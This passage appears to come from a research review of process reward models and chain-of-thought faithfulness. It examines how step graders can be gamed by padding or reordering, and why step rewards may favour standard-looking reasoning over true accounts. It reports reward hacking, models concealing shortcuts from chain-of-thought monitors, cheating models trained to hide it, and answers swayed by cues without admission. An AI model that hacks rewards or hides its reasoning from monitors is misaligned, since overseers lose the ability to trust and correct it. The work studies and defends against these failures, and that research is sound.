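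Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. Rezaei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) also warn, in *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps*, that PRM scores often don't match the correctness of the final answer. But some of the evidence in *Reward Under Attack* shows that the graders do check part of the mathematics. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer fitted, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. The graders still have weaknesses, which reinforcement learning is good at finding.

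### Padding and reordering

Shihab and colleagues changed the form of solutions while trying to keep their content the same. They padded solutions with restatements, put steps in a different order wherever the logic allowed, or added phrases such as "clearly". They used 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate mistake, and measured how well each PRM's scores correlated with correctness. Padding and reordering had the larger effects:

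| Grader | Correlation before changes | Drop after padding | Drop after reordering | Scores up by over 10% after padding | Scores up by over 10% after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |

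Even before any changes, none of the correlations was above 0.434. Math-Shepherd and Skywork were more sensitive to the order of the steps, while Qwen and DeepSeek were more sensitive to the number of steps. Qwen's result may partly depend on how the researchers combined the scores. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum score for the same grader. Padding can't directly raise a minimum, though extra lines can change how the grader scores the lines after them.

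Some of the changes in score may have been justified. Three people checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and judged that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. The researchers removed the invalid solutions found in the sample, but any among the unchecked solutions would have remained.

A reordered solution is only mildly unusual, because it uses the same method. None of these experiments compared two valid methods for the same problem. A direct test would take pairs of correct solutions, one standard and one not, have mathematicians confirm every step of both, and check whether the PRM scores them equally. The two solutions in each pair would also need to be of similar length, since padding alone can shift the scores.

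Lightman and colleagues give one encouraging example, a trigonometry problem that their solution-writing model solved in only 0.1% of its attempts, by applying several identities in an order that was far from obvious. The PRM identified the correct solution. This suggests that a grader trained on human judgments of validity can accept a surprising sequence of steps, but the researchers chose the example by hand, and a rare solution isn't necessarily unconventional.

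### Unfamiliar ways of writing

Reasoning models, which learn to think at length before answering, write differently from the models whose solutions most graders trained on. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. At every step, a model proposed five continuations and the Qwen PRM picked one. This improved accuracy for four standard mathematical models, in some cases by more than 70% relative to the starting level. It gave no benefit for three reasoning models, and sometimes reduced their accuracy by up to 14%.

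To find out why, the researchers trained simple linear models to predict the PRM's final score from the activity in each of its layers. For standard solutions, the score was nearly impossible to predict from the early layers and became easier to predict in the second half of the network. For the reasoning models' text, predictions were already fairly good at the second layer, which suggests that the score depended on something superficial.

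They also broke down the activity in a middle layer into 32,768 features and found 50 that responded mainly to reasoning models' text. Ten responded to mathematical content, and the other 40 to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers selected the features for distinguishing one kind of text from the other, and formatting is an obvious difference between the two. A feature can respond to blank lines without much affecting the score. The loss of accuracy also has a less damning possible explanation. Reasoning models try things out, express doubt and backtrack, and a grader that favors the most correct-looking next line may steer them away from doing so. Either way, the grader did worse with a style of reasoning that was new to it, even though these models were often good at mathematics.

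### Attempts to build better graders

One response is to train the grader against an opponent. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) have one model alter correct steps to introduce errors while a PRM tries to spot them. The altering model gets +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the PRM catches, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. As the altering model learns to make subtler mistakes, the PRM has to keep improving.

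When the PRM then guided other models through new problems, their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best earlier PRM. The average gain was 5.3 points on types of problem that the PRM hadn't trained on, but there was little or no difference on problems like those in its training. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.4% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 84.3% using an earlier method. On a set of familiar problems, it scored 91.4%, compared with 91.6% using the earlier method.

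These tests used the PRM to choose steps, so they don't show whether it would still work as the target of training, where Skywork and Qwen failed. The method may also introduce a bias. Juneja and colleagues decide whether an altered step is wrong by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. A valid step that takes a different route could fail this comparison, and the PRM would then learn to reject it.

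Another response is to change how steps earn credit. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow, so ten extra harmless lines that score 0.9 each add 9 to the total. Minimum-form credit instead uses the lowest score that follows, so extra harmless lines add nothing and one bad step lowers the credit of every step that led to it. Tiwari and colleagues think that taking the minimum is why their search for text that raises the score failed on Qwen.

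But scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step also let the empty sentence score well, since a solution with only one harmless line has nothing to pull its score down. The obvious fix is to reward the right answer as well as the steps, which Tiwari and colleagues recommend. The details matter, as the sub-steps in *ScalePRM* show, but one design tested there did better than training on known right answers.

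Other kinds of grader may also be harder to mislead. Shihab and colleagues had an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, judge the steps. Its scores had a correlation of 0.340 with correctness, slightly lower than for most of the PRMs, but padding reduced that correlation by only 0.010 and reordering by only 0.014. Taking the lower of its score and Math-Shepherd's was the most balanced of three simple defences, though it was only moderately good at identifying altered solutions.

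*LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary language. Lean checks only whether a step follows, so in principle its labels shouldn't penalise an unusual route. A perfect grader of this kind would give full marks both to the solution that used upper and lower bounds to find 36 + 59 and to the schoolbook solution, whichever method the network had really used.

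## Whether step rewards favour true reports or standard solutions

A step grader is given only the problem and the written steps, so it cannot score a true account of the model's method above a false one that reads just as well. If the true account looks odd, the false one may score higher.

### What the reward depends on

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe training on step rewards as a search for the model with the highest value of

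J = E[ R₁(x, y₁) + R₂(x, y₂) + … + R_K(x, y_K) ]

Here x is the problem, y_k is all the text up to the end of step k, and R_k is the score for that step. E is an average over the problems and the texts the model might write. Outcome supervision is the special case where every score except the last is zero.

The model's real method, m, isn't in the formula and can affect J only by changing what the model writes. If two models with different methods write the same texts with the same probabilities on every problem, they earn the same average reward. This is true for any grader who works only from the text, however skilled.

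"On every problem" is a demanding condition. A model that has memorised 29 can write the same steps for the pen problem as one that multiplies and subtracts, but it will fail when Mia buys 4 boxes. Varied training problems therefore do influence which method a model learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example of training without variety, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. Moving the coin would have distinguished the two habits. But no choice of problem distinguishes ordinary addition modulo 7 from the circle method, because both give the right answer on every input.

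### Three models and one sum

Suppose three models must compute 5 + 4 modulo 7 and show their steps. Model A calculates as it writes. Models B and C both get the answer by adding rotations on circles and differ only in what they write. The step scores are invented, and the reward is their average.

| Model | How it gets 2 | What it writes | Step scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works out 9 and writes it, then reads the 9 and takes away 7 | "5 + 4 = 9" / "9 − 7 = 2" | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 |
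| B | Circles, whatever it has written | "5 + 4 = 9" / "9 − 7 = 2" | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 |
| C | Circles, whatever it has written | "The angles come to 102.9°, 205.7° and 308.6°" / "Only 2 fits all three" | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.45 |

A and B get the same score, although A's steps are faithful and B's are not. C's steps are also valid and faithful, but C scores lower because the grader can't follow them. Outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, would give all three models 1, so it neither encourages nor punishes C's honesty.

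To see how this affects training, imagine one network that uses circles and writes B's text with probability q and C's text the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.97q + 0.45(1 − q). Differentiating this with respect to the log-odds of writing B's text gives the average push from each update:

push ∝ q(1 − q) × (0.97 − 0.45)

If the network writes each text half the time, the push towards the schoolbook text is 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.13. The push stays positive until the network has almost stopped writing C's text. A similar network that wrote only the schoolbook text, but switched between A's method and B's, would get no push towards either method because both would earn the same reward. Other influences, such as weight decay or how easy each method is to learn, would determine which method it used.

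C's low score is an assumption. Pan and colleagues point out that a grader learns from a limited set of texts and has to extrapolate to the rest, and that even a small change in wording can create a text it wasn't trained on. A real PRM might therefore give C's lines a high score by accident, but that score wouldn't depend on whether the lines were true of the network.

### When a written step is wrong

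A and B stop tying if one of them makes a slip. Suppose both write "5 + 4 = 8". A reads the 8 and continues "8 − 7 = 1". B already has its answer from the circles and continues "8 − 7 = 2". A grader who judges each line on its own would accept A's second line and reject B's:

| Reward | A after the slip | B after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Average step score (0.05 and 0.95 for A, 0.05 and 0.05 for B) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
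| The same, plus 1 for the right answer | 0.50 | 1.05 |

Step grading has an advantage here because the inconsistency is visible in the text, and a reward based only on steps favours the model that uses what it writes. Adding a reward for the right answer reverses this, much as Wang, Alazali and Zhong's small transformers learned from corrupted steps to ignore what they wrote.

The advantage depends on how people label steps after a mistake. DeepMind's rule counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so A's second line would score no better than B's. OpenAI's labellers mostly stopped at the first negative step, so the second line would usually have no label. The signal also becomes rarer as models make fewer mistakes.

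### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through cameras. One network predicts what will happen in the vault. Developers then train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

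Two different reporters would do well in this training. A **direct translator** puts into words what the predicting network has worked out about the diamond. A **human simulator** predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. Both get full scores whenever the person would be right. But if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predicting network has taken this into account, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

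Model B resembles the human simulator, because its text is what a person would expect to read. Model C resembles the direct translator. Model A's report is both true and what a person would expect, so the developers can't tell from its high marks which kind of reporter they have.

The comparison isn't exact, and the differences mostly make the problem worse for step grading. People can sometimes check whether the diamond is in the vault, and then the direct translator loses nothing by being honest. An ordinary step grader never checks which method the model used, and C loses marks even on the training problems. A human simulator also has to work out what somebody would believe in a new situation, which could be difficult, while B only has to write a kind of solution that is common in its training text.

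Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for being complicated or for using a lot of computation, hoping this would favour honest ones. For each penalty, they could describe a case where it wouldn't. The predicting network might represent the world so differently from a person that translating its conclusions takes more work than simulating the person. They wanted a training method that would succeed even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe one coherent way for it to fail. Their argument shows that a model like B is possible, but not how often training would produce one.

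### Replies to the argument

One reply is that some written steps can't be a mere performance, because the model needs them to reach its answer. This seems right for problems too long to solve in one forward pass. On those problems, no model could be like B, which has its answer regardless of what it writes.

However, the text is linked to the method because the task is difficult, not because the steps are graded. A model trained only on answers would also have to use its text. The link is coarse, since it doesn't show how the network produced each line, and it weakens as models do more in a single pass. This matters in practice because OpenAI has relied partly on chains of thought for monitorability, which it describes as a core part of its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough).

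Another reply is that if training favours simpler solutions, it should produce A, because A uses one process to find the answer and write the steps, while B needs a separate process for each. The networks that Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained on clean data did use their written step.

But those networks learned the steps and the answers together, from scratch. A large language model begins reinforcement learning after it has already read a great deal of worked arithmetic and developed its own ways of adding. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 by one method and describe another before anyone asked it to explain that sum. A model like that already has B's two processes and would have to learn A's single one. The simplicity reply therefore probably works better for tasks that are new to the model than for school mathematics.

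A grader who understood rotation could check C's angles in a few seconds and give both lines 0.97. That would remove the penalty, which is a good reason to use capable graders, but it would only leave C tied with A and B. It would also give full marks to a fourth model that adds 5 and 4 in the ordinary way, takes away 7, and then writes C's lines about angles because similar text had scored well. A grader who accepts unusual methods still can't distinguish a model that uses one from a model that has learned to write as if it does.

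The most awkward reply is that a model with no access to its own method will hardly ever write a true report such as C, and training can't reinforce a text that the model doesn't produce. Haiku gave no sign of being able to describe its two paths. If the network writes C's text once in 1,000 attempts, the q(1 − q) in the formula for the push is about 0.001 instead of 0.25, so the push towards the schoolbook text is 250 times weaker than when the two texts are equally common.

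In this case, the model would produce almost no honest reports for step grading to suppress. The result is still a model like B, but a grader that accepted nonstandard solutions would change nothing until the model could produce true reports, which it might learn to do from examples or from training in self-description. The grader matters much more for a model that already gives true reports some of the time.

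### Faithful to a source

Step rewards can improve properties that a grader can check. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied questions that come with source documents. They call a step context-faithful if the documents support every claim in it, or if it follows logically from them. They distinguish this from process faithfulness, which is whether the steps reflect how the model actually decided, and a step can have either property without the other.

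Suppose a passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and a model writes "The passage says 1932". The step is context-faithful, but if the model ignored the passage and remembered the date from training, the step would misdescribe where the answer came from.

Context faithfulness gives a step grader something useful to do. Among the *GRACE* test solutions that contained at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so a grader who checked only answers would have approved them. (Pham and colleagues chose difficult cases for this test, and the share may be different in ordinary use.)

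They then trained three sizes of the model Qwen3, either with a reward for the answer alone or with an added reward from a step grader. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored how well the source supported the steps:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Reward for answers only | Reward for answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
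| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Compared with the answer-only reward, the step reward raised the score by 11 points for the smallest model, 1 point for the middle one and 3 points for the largest. Accuracy also improved. Scoring with a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave the same pattern.

The judges weren't independent of the grader. Its training labels came from three language models that mostly agreed. One was Qwen3.5-27B, which was also the first judge, and another was closely related to the second judge. Some of the gain may therefore come from steps that these particular models tend to rate highly. Even so, the steps probably improved, because the smallest model's gain was large.

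None of this conflicts with the indifference argument. The documents are part of x and the steps are part of y, so R(x, y) can measure context faithfulness. Process faithfulness is a relation between y and m, and R doesn't take m as an input. *GRACE* is good evidence that step rewards can make a model stick to its sources, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that it shows anything about the model's method.

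### Graders and admissions

To study a model's real method, researchers have mostly used questions where they control one cause of the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases where the cue made a model switch its answer, and used a judge model to check whether the chain of thought said or implied that the cue had changed the answer. A chain of thought that only repeated the professor's opinion did not count.

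They compared reasoning models with ordinary models. These are some of the shares of switched answers where the model admitted the influence:

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
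| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

With a fifth kind of cue, where the user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model admitted the influence.

DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct answers, whereas developers of ordinary models have often used reward models that score the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans suggest that this explains part of the gap. A reward model that sees only one response has no evidence that the answer switched. It may score a true admission as if it were made up, or score a confident solution above one that wavers.

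To test this, they sampled each reasoning model repeatedly until they had two responses with the same answer, one that admitted the cue's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o scored how well each response followed the user's instructions, from 0 to 10. Excluding ties, the response without the admission scored higher in 63% (Gemini) to 71% (Qwen) of pairs. A reward based only on the final answer would have scored both responses equally.

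This is the closest published parallel to B beating C, but GPT-4o stood in for reward models that Chua and Evans couldn't access, and it scored whole responses instead of steps. It preferred the silent response in 63% of decided cases, which is only a moderate bias, although reinforcement learning can amplify it over many updates.

The admissions also described bad reasoning. Unlike C's circles, which are a good method, "I should respect the professor's choice" is a poor reason for an answer about archaeology, and a grader who cares about validity should mark it down. But in the example Chua and Evans print, the silent response supports its wrong answer with a false claim about the Hohokam culture. It gets 9 and the honest response gets 0, though a grader who knew the subject would have failed both.

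Two of their smaller results concern whether models can admit what influenced them. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning didn't significantly increase admissions, but training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did. A version of Llama-70B trained this way admitted the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original almost never did. Models can evidently learn to disclose influences by imitation, but they could do so here because the influence was a sentence in the prompt, which is much easier to describe than a computation spread over many neurons.

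### Google's pressure on written reasoning

Google has since published results from a training run that directly optimised a model's written reasoning. The run involved reward hacking, where a model earns reward through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *CoT Monitoring* that optimising a chain of thought directly can teach a model to hide its intentions.

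The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of the run:

- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common;
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

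In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the model stopped mentioning shortcuts because of the pressure on its reasoning, rather than because its writing became more concise during training.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 26% rise was a rise in shortcuts, from 100 early in the run to 126 at the end. The shortcuts the model did not mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A careful reader could still have seen most of the shortcuts. The use of hacking vocabulary fell much further than the number of mentioned shortcuts, so the model may often have kept describing its shortcuts in blander words.

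The evidence comes from a single small run that wasn't part of any production model, but the result is what one would expect from the indifference argument. Pressure on the text changed the text without making the shortcuts less common. The shortcuts presumably still earned reward in other ways.

### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reports in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders accidentally saw and scored the chains of thought of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the chain of thought would damage monitorability, and it still aims to avoid grading it.

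OpenAI showed an early draft of the post to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's reviewer welcomes the publication in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and notes that OpenAI changed the post to address the most important criticisms.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic too. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show whether the reward influenced what the models wrote, or in which direction.

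The findings from Google and OpenAI are compatible. A grader who can see the reasoning creates pressure against a disclosure only if the disclosure lowers the score. If the grader in Google's run marked down signs of hacking, it would have given the lowest scores to reasoning that discussed shortcuts openly. A grader looking for something else, such as a helpful tone in the final reply, might give almost the same score whether or not the reasoning disclosed a shortcut. The companies also used different models, and their tests may have differed in sensitivity.

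The models' ability to shape their own reasoning could also matter. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that this ability was low across frontier reasoning models. It presented this as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on purpose will find it hard to hide things from a monitor. By November, OpenAI's researchers had found that reinforcement learning can increase the ability. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more of it than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model. This might partly explain why Google's run showed an effect, but nobody has tested it.

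A model's poor control over its text is less reassuring about arithmetic, because Haiku did not need deliberate control to explain addition differently from how it added.

### From shortcuts to unusual methods

The Google and OpenAI studies concern misbehaviour, or the ability to detect it. Neither included a model with a harmless but unconventional method, such as adding on circles, so applying their results to that case is an inference.

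Part of the inference is fairly safe. Reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward, whether or not the grader meant a low score as a penalty for wrongdoing. If a true report about circles regularly scores 0.45 and a schoolbook solution scores 0.97, the update will favour the schoolbook solution.

The size of the effect is much harder to infer from Google's run. A penalty on hacking targets something a grader can recognise, so it should fall consistently on the same kinds of sentence. Graders might score an unfamiliar calculation differently, and a weaker or less consistent difference in scores would teach the model less. The model in Google's run also mentioned 88.8% of its hacks at the start of training, so there were plenty of admissions to discourage. If current models describe their arithmetic no better than Haiku did, true reports will be too rare for step grading to reduce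 them much further.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could take a small language model that does modular addition using circles, confirm the method with causal tests, and teach it by imitation to write the schoolbook account half the time and the circle account the other half. They could then train one copy with a step grader and another on answers alone. No published study seems to have done this. The experiment would be worth repeating with a model that actually adds first and then subtracts the modulus. If the argument is right, and the two models write the same texts at the start, the grader should at first push both towards the same account, even though it describes how only one of them works.

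## Rewards that test the steps against the model's computation

A reward can depend on a model's real method only if the grader uses more than the question and the written steps. Researchers have tried measuring how the answer changes when the steps change, how the model behaves on an altered question, and what happens when they interfere with its network. Most of these measurements test whether the answer depends on the written steps, and few test whether the steps describe the algorithm the model used. A grader would need the latter kind of test to reject "I carried the 1" as an account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

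### Rewarding text that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output that the question alone doesn't. The quantity is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the question, Z the chain of thought and O the output. To estimate it, they sample n solutions to the same question. They then compare how probable each output is after its own chain of thought with how probable it is, on average, after all n. Solution i gets the reward

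r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where π is the probability that the model itself gives and |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens.

Suppose a model writes four chains of steps for the pen problem. Two lead to 29, and the other two contain an error and lead to 28. If the model gives 29 a probability of 0.9 after each of the first two chains and 0.1 after each of the others, the average probability of 29 is 0.5. With one-token answers, each 29 then earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. Each 28 can earn the same, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the model would give 29 the same probability whatever steps it had written, the reward would be 0.

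Unlike a step grade, this reward depends on the real method, because the output can vary with the chain of thought only if the network uses it. Suppose two models add 5 and 4 modulo 7, one calculating as it writes and the other using circles regardless of what it has written. If the first occasionally makes a mistake in its steps and carries it through to a wrong answer, it can earn the reward, while the second gets 0. But if neither ever makes a mistake, both always answer 2 and get 0. Similarly, a model that always answers 95 to 36 + 59 gets 0 whichever method it uses.

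The first experiments added this reward to reinforcement learning on tasks with a built-in loophole. One of these, a mathematics task, accepted any negative number as correct. A model trained on the task reward alone learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give a negative answer, although nobody had graded its reasoning. Outcome supervision can therefore also produce reasoning that doesn't match the answer. With the mutual-information reward added, the model never started using the loophole, even when training also rewarded it for satisfying a monitor. On a task that involved translating theorems into formal language, the reward reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

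In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the reward in a separate stage after other training. They cap it for the most informative chains so that the least informative ones have the most effect on the update. They also penalise the model for changing the outputs it gives after a fixed chain of thought. Without that penalty, a model could earn the reward by developing a private code in which a harmless phrase stands for a particular answer.

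They tested this on a model that they had trained to cheat on programming problems and conceal it. The monitor in the table read only the chain of thought:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that passed all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor flagged by mistake | 2.9% | 3.9% |

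Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain. Rewarding length instead made the chains of thought about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

The model could have improved by describing its old behaviour openly, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or by changing both its reasoning and its behaviour, which they call replacement. They had one version of the model write code from the other's chains of thought, and found that the rise in correct programs came mostly from replacement. The trained model wrote reasoning that the original would also have turned into correct code. This is a good result, but the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining cheating.

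Anwar and colleagues say they study whether the text signals what the model will do, not whether it fully describes the computation. The earlier paper also proves that positive mutual information is necessary for a chain of thought to help a monitor, but not sufficient, since the information might concern something irrelevant to the monitor. Another worry is that a model may repeat the answer in its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues told a model that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, the share of chains containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064, probably because repeating the answer adds little when the other chains lead to the same answer.

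### Blocking the shortcut from question to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information to pass from the question P to the chain of thought C, and from there to the answer A, with no direct route from P to A. This gives them three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain of thought leaves little doubt about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
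- **Completeness:** given the chain of thought, the question adds almost nothing, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

For the last two, they measured how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the network's representation of each token, and what share of that sensitivity falls on the question or on the chain of thought. They checked these measures on cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of such cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order as the judges did. A more obvious test of necessity, hiding the chain of thought and measuring how far the answer probabilities move, ranked them in the opposite order. Two models provide little evidence for validating a measure, but the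 disagreement shows that tests that sound equivalent can rank models differently.

Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the update. The most direct prevents the answer tokens from reading the question while the software computes the update. Another, CoT Gradient, leaves the computation unchanged but lets only positions in the chain of thought contribute to the weight change. A third blocks the learning signal from answer to question, and the fourth disturbs the network's representation of the question to make it a less reliable source.

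Under standard training, a small model given arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time learned to follow the hints and seldom mentioned them. All four changes made it mention them much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong. On a code-repair task, every version learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table, and passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. The table almost never appeared in the chain of thought after standard training, but appeared far more often with three of the four changes.

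The effect also carried over when Jia and colleagues trained a larger model on ordinary mathematics without hints and then gave it wrong hints. The CoT Gradient version followed them about as often as the standard version, but when it did follow a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint roughly 90% of the time.

A model can meet all three conditions and still give a false account. Suppose the model that adds by circles writes "5 + 4 = 9, 9 − 7 = 2" and has learned to copy its final answer from the last line. That line determines the answer, the question adds no further information about it, and changing the written 2 changes the answer. But the network still used circles to produce that 2, because it has access to the whole question when it generates the working, even if it doesn't when it generates the final answer.

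Extending the restriction to the working, so that each line had to rely on the one before, might have a different effect, though Jia and colleagues didn't test this. If the model had to get the tens digit of 36 + 59 from a written carry, "carry the 1" would become true because training had changed the computation to match the report. This wouldn't reveal how the model used to add, but changing the computation could be the better outcome for someone who wants a model to follow an approved process.

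### Removing steps written after the answer

A model often goes on writing after it could have answered. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, call this reasoning theatre and train models to do less of it. They interrupt a solution after each step, tell the model to answer immediately, and record the first step at which the answer is right:

c = min { t : the forced answer after steps 1 to t is right }

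Every step after c counts as theatre. In the pen problem, that would include a third line such as "Let me confirm that 36 − 7 is 29".

Interrupting every solution during reinforcement learning would be slow, so their method, ProFIL, uses a probe. This is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and estimates the probability that a step comes after c. Parekh and Goyal train it once on the original model and then freeze both the probe and a copy of that model. During training, the frozen copy processes each new solution, and the probe's average estimate p̄ decides whether the solution keeps its reward:

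reward = (reward for a right answer) if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ was 0.2 for programming and 0.5 elsewhere. Correct solutions with too much theatre therefore earn nothing.

The reported reductions in theatre range from 11% to 100% across four sets of problems, but the 100% is a fall from three flagged solutions in 500 to none. The programming result is much stronger, as the number flagged fell from 35 of 131 to 10. A GPT-4.1 judge that didn't see the probe's scores rated 73% of a sample as faithful, up from 49%. A penalty on length produced shorter solutions but increased the number flagged to 49, so the probe responds to something other than length.

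The effect on programming accuracy is less clear. The trained model's best score during training was higher than the baseline's, but in the final test it solved 24 problems and the baseline solved 28. With only one training run per condition, the difference could be chance. It could also be a side effect of the filter, which mostly takes rewards away from theatrical solutions. The baseline's most theatrical solutions were right about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for its least theatrical ones.

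Parekh and Goyal say they measure when the answer becomes available, not whether the visible steps caused it. The difference matters for easy sums. A model that can do 36 + 59 in one forward pass can answer correctly after any first line, so by their definition every later line is theatre. This would be true whether the lines recited the schoolbook method or accurately described Haiku's two paths.

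The probe also reads the activity of the frozen copy, not that of the model in training. ProFIL's reward therefore depends only on the question and the written solution. Two models that write the same solution to the same question get the same score, even if their networks computed it differently.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model would do in a different case. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this into a training signal. A second model, the simulator, reads a question x, the model's chain of thought z and its answer y. It then predicts the model's answer to a changed question x′:

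score = 1 if simulator(x, z, y, x′) = the model's actual answer to x′, and 0 otherwise

In the main experiments, x contains a cue such as the user's opinion, and x′ is the same question without the cue. If the chain of thought identifies the cue as decisive, the simulator can predict that the model's answer will change when the cue is removed. Falsely identifying the cue as decisive lowers the model's score, so the model can't succeed by doing this every time.

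When a chain of thought fails, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. This method reached a score of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning without rewriting, which depends on good examples occurring on their own, took more than ten. After training, one model was asked about eating a husband's last doughnut. It first argued that this was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and sided with the user.

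On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that a monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to cues that the model hadn't seen in training, but barely to cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. On a combined measure of detections and false alarms, scores rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

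Hase and Potts also tried more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question. On these, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 percentage points. In two of the four sets of questions, the improvement came from the answers becoming easier to predict, with no extra help from the chain of thought. Training on cues didn't transfer to these general changes.

This method comes closer than the previous ones to testing the content of an explanation, because a false statement about a cue leads to a wrong prediction. But it can distinguish only methods that lead to different answers, so it couldn't tell ordinary addition modulo 7 from the circle method. For 36 + 59, the simulator can add as well as the model can. Hase and Potts keep only the general changes where the simulator and the model disagree about the right answer, and a model that never makes addition mistakes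 would provide none.

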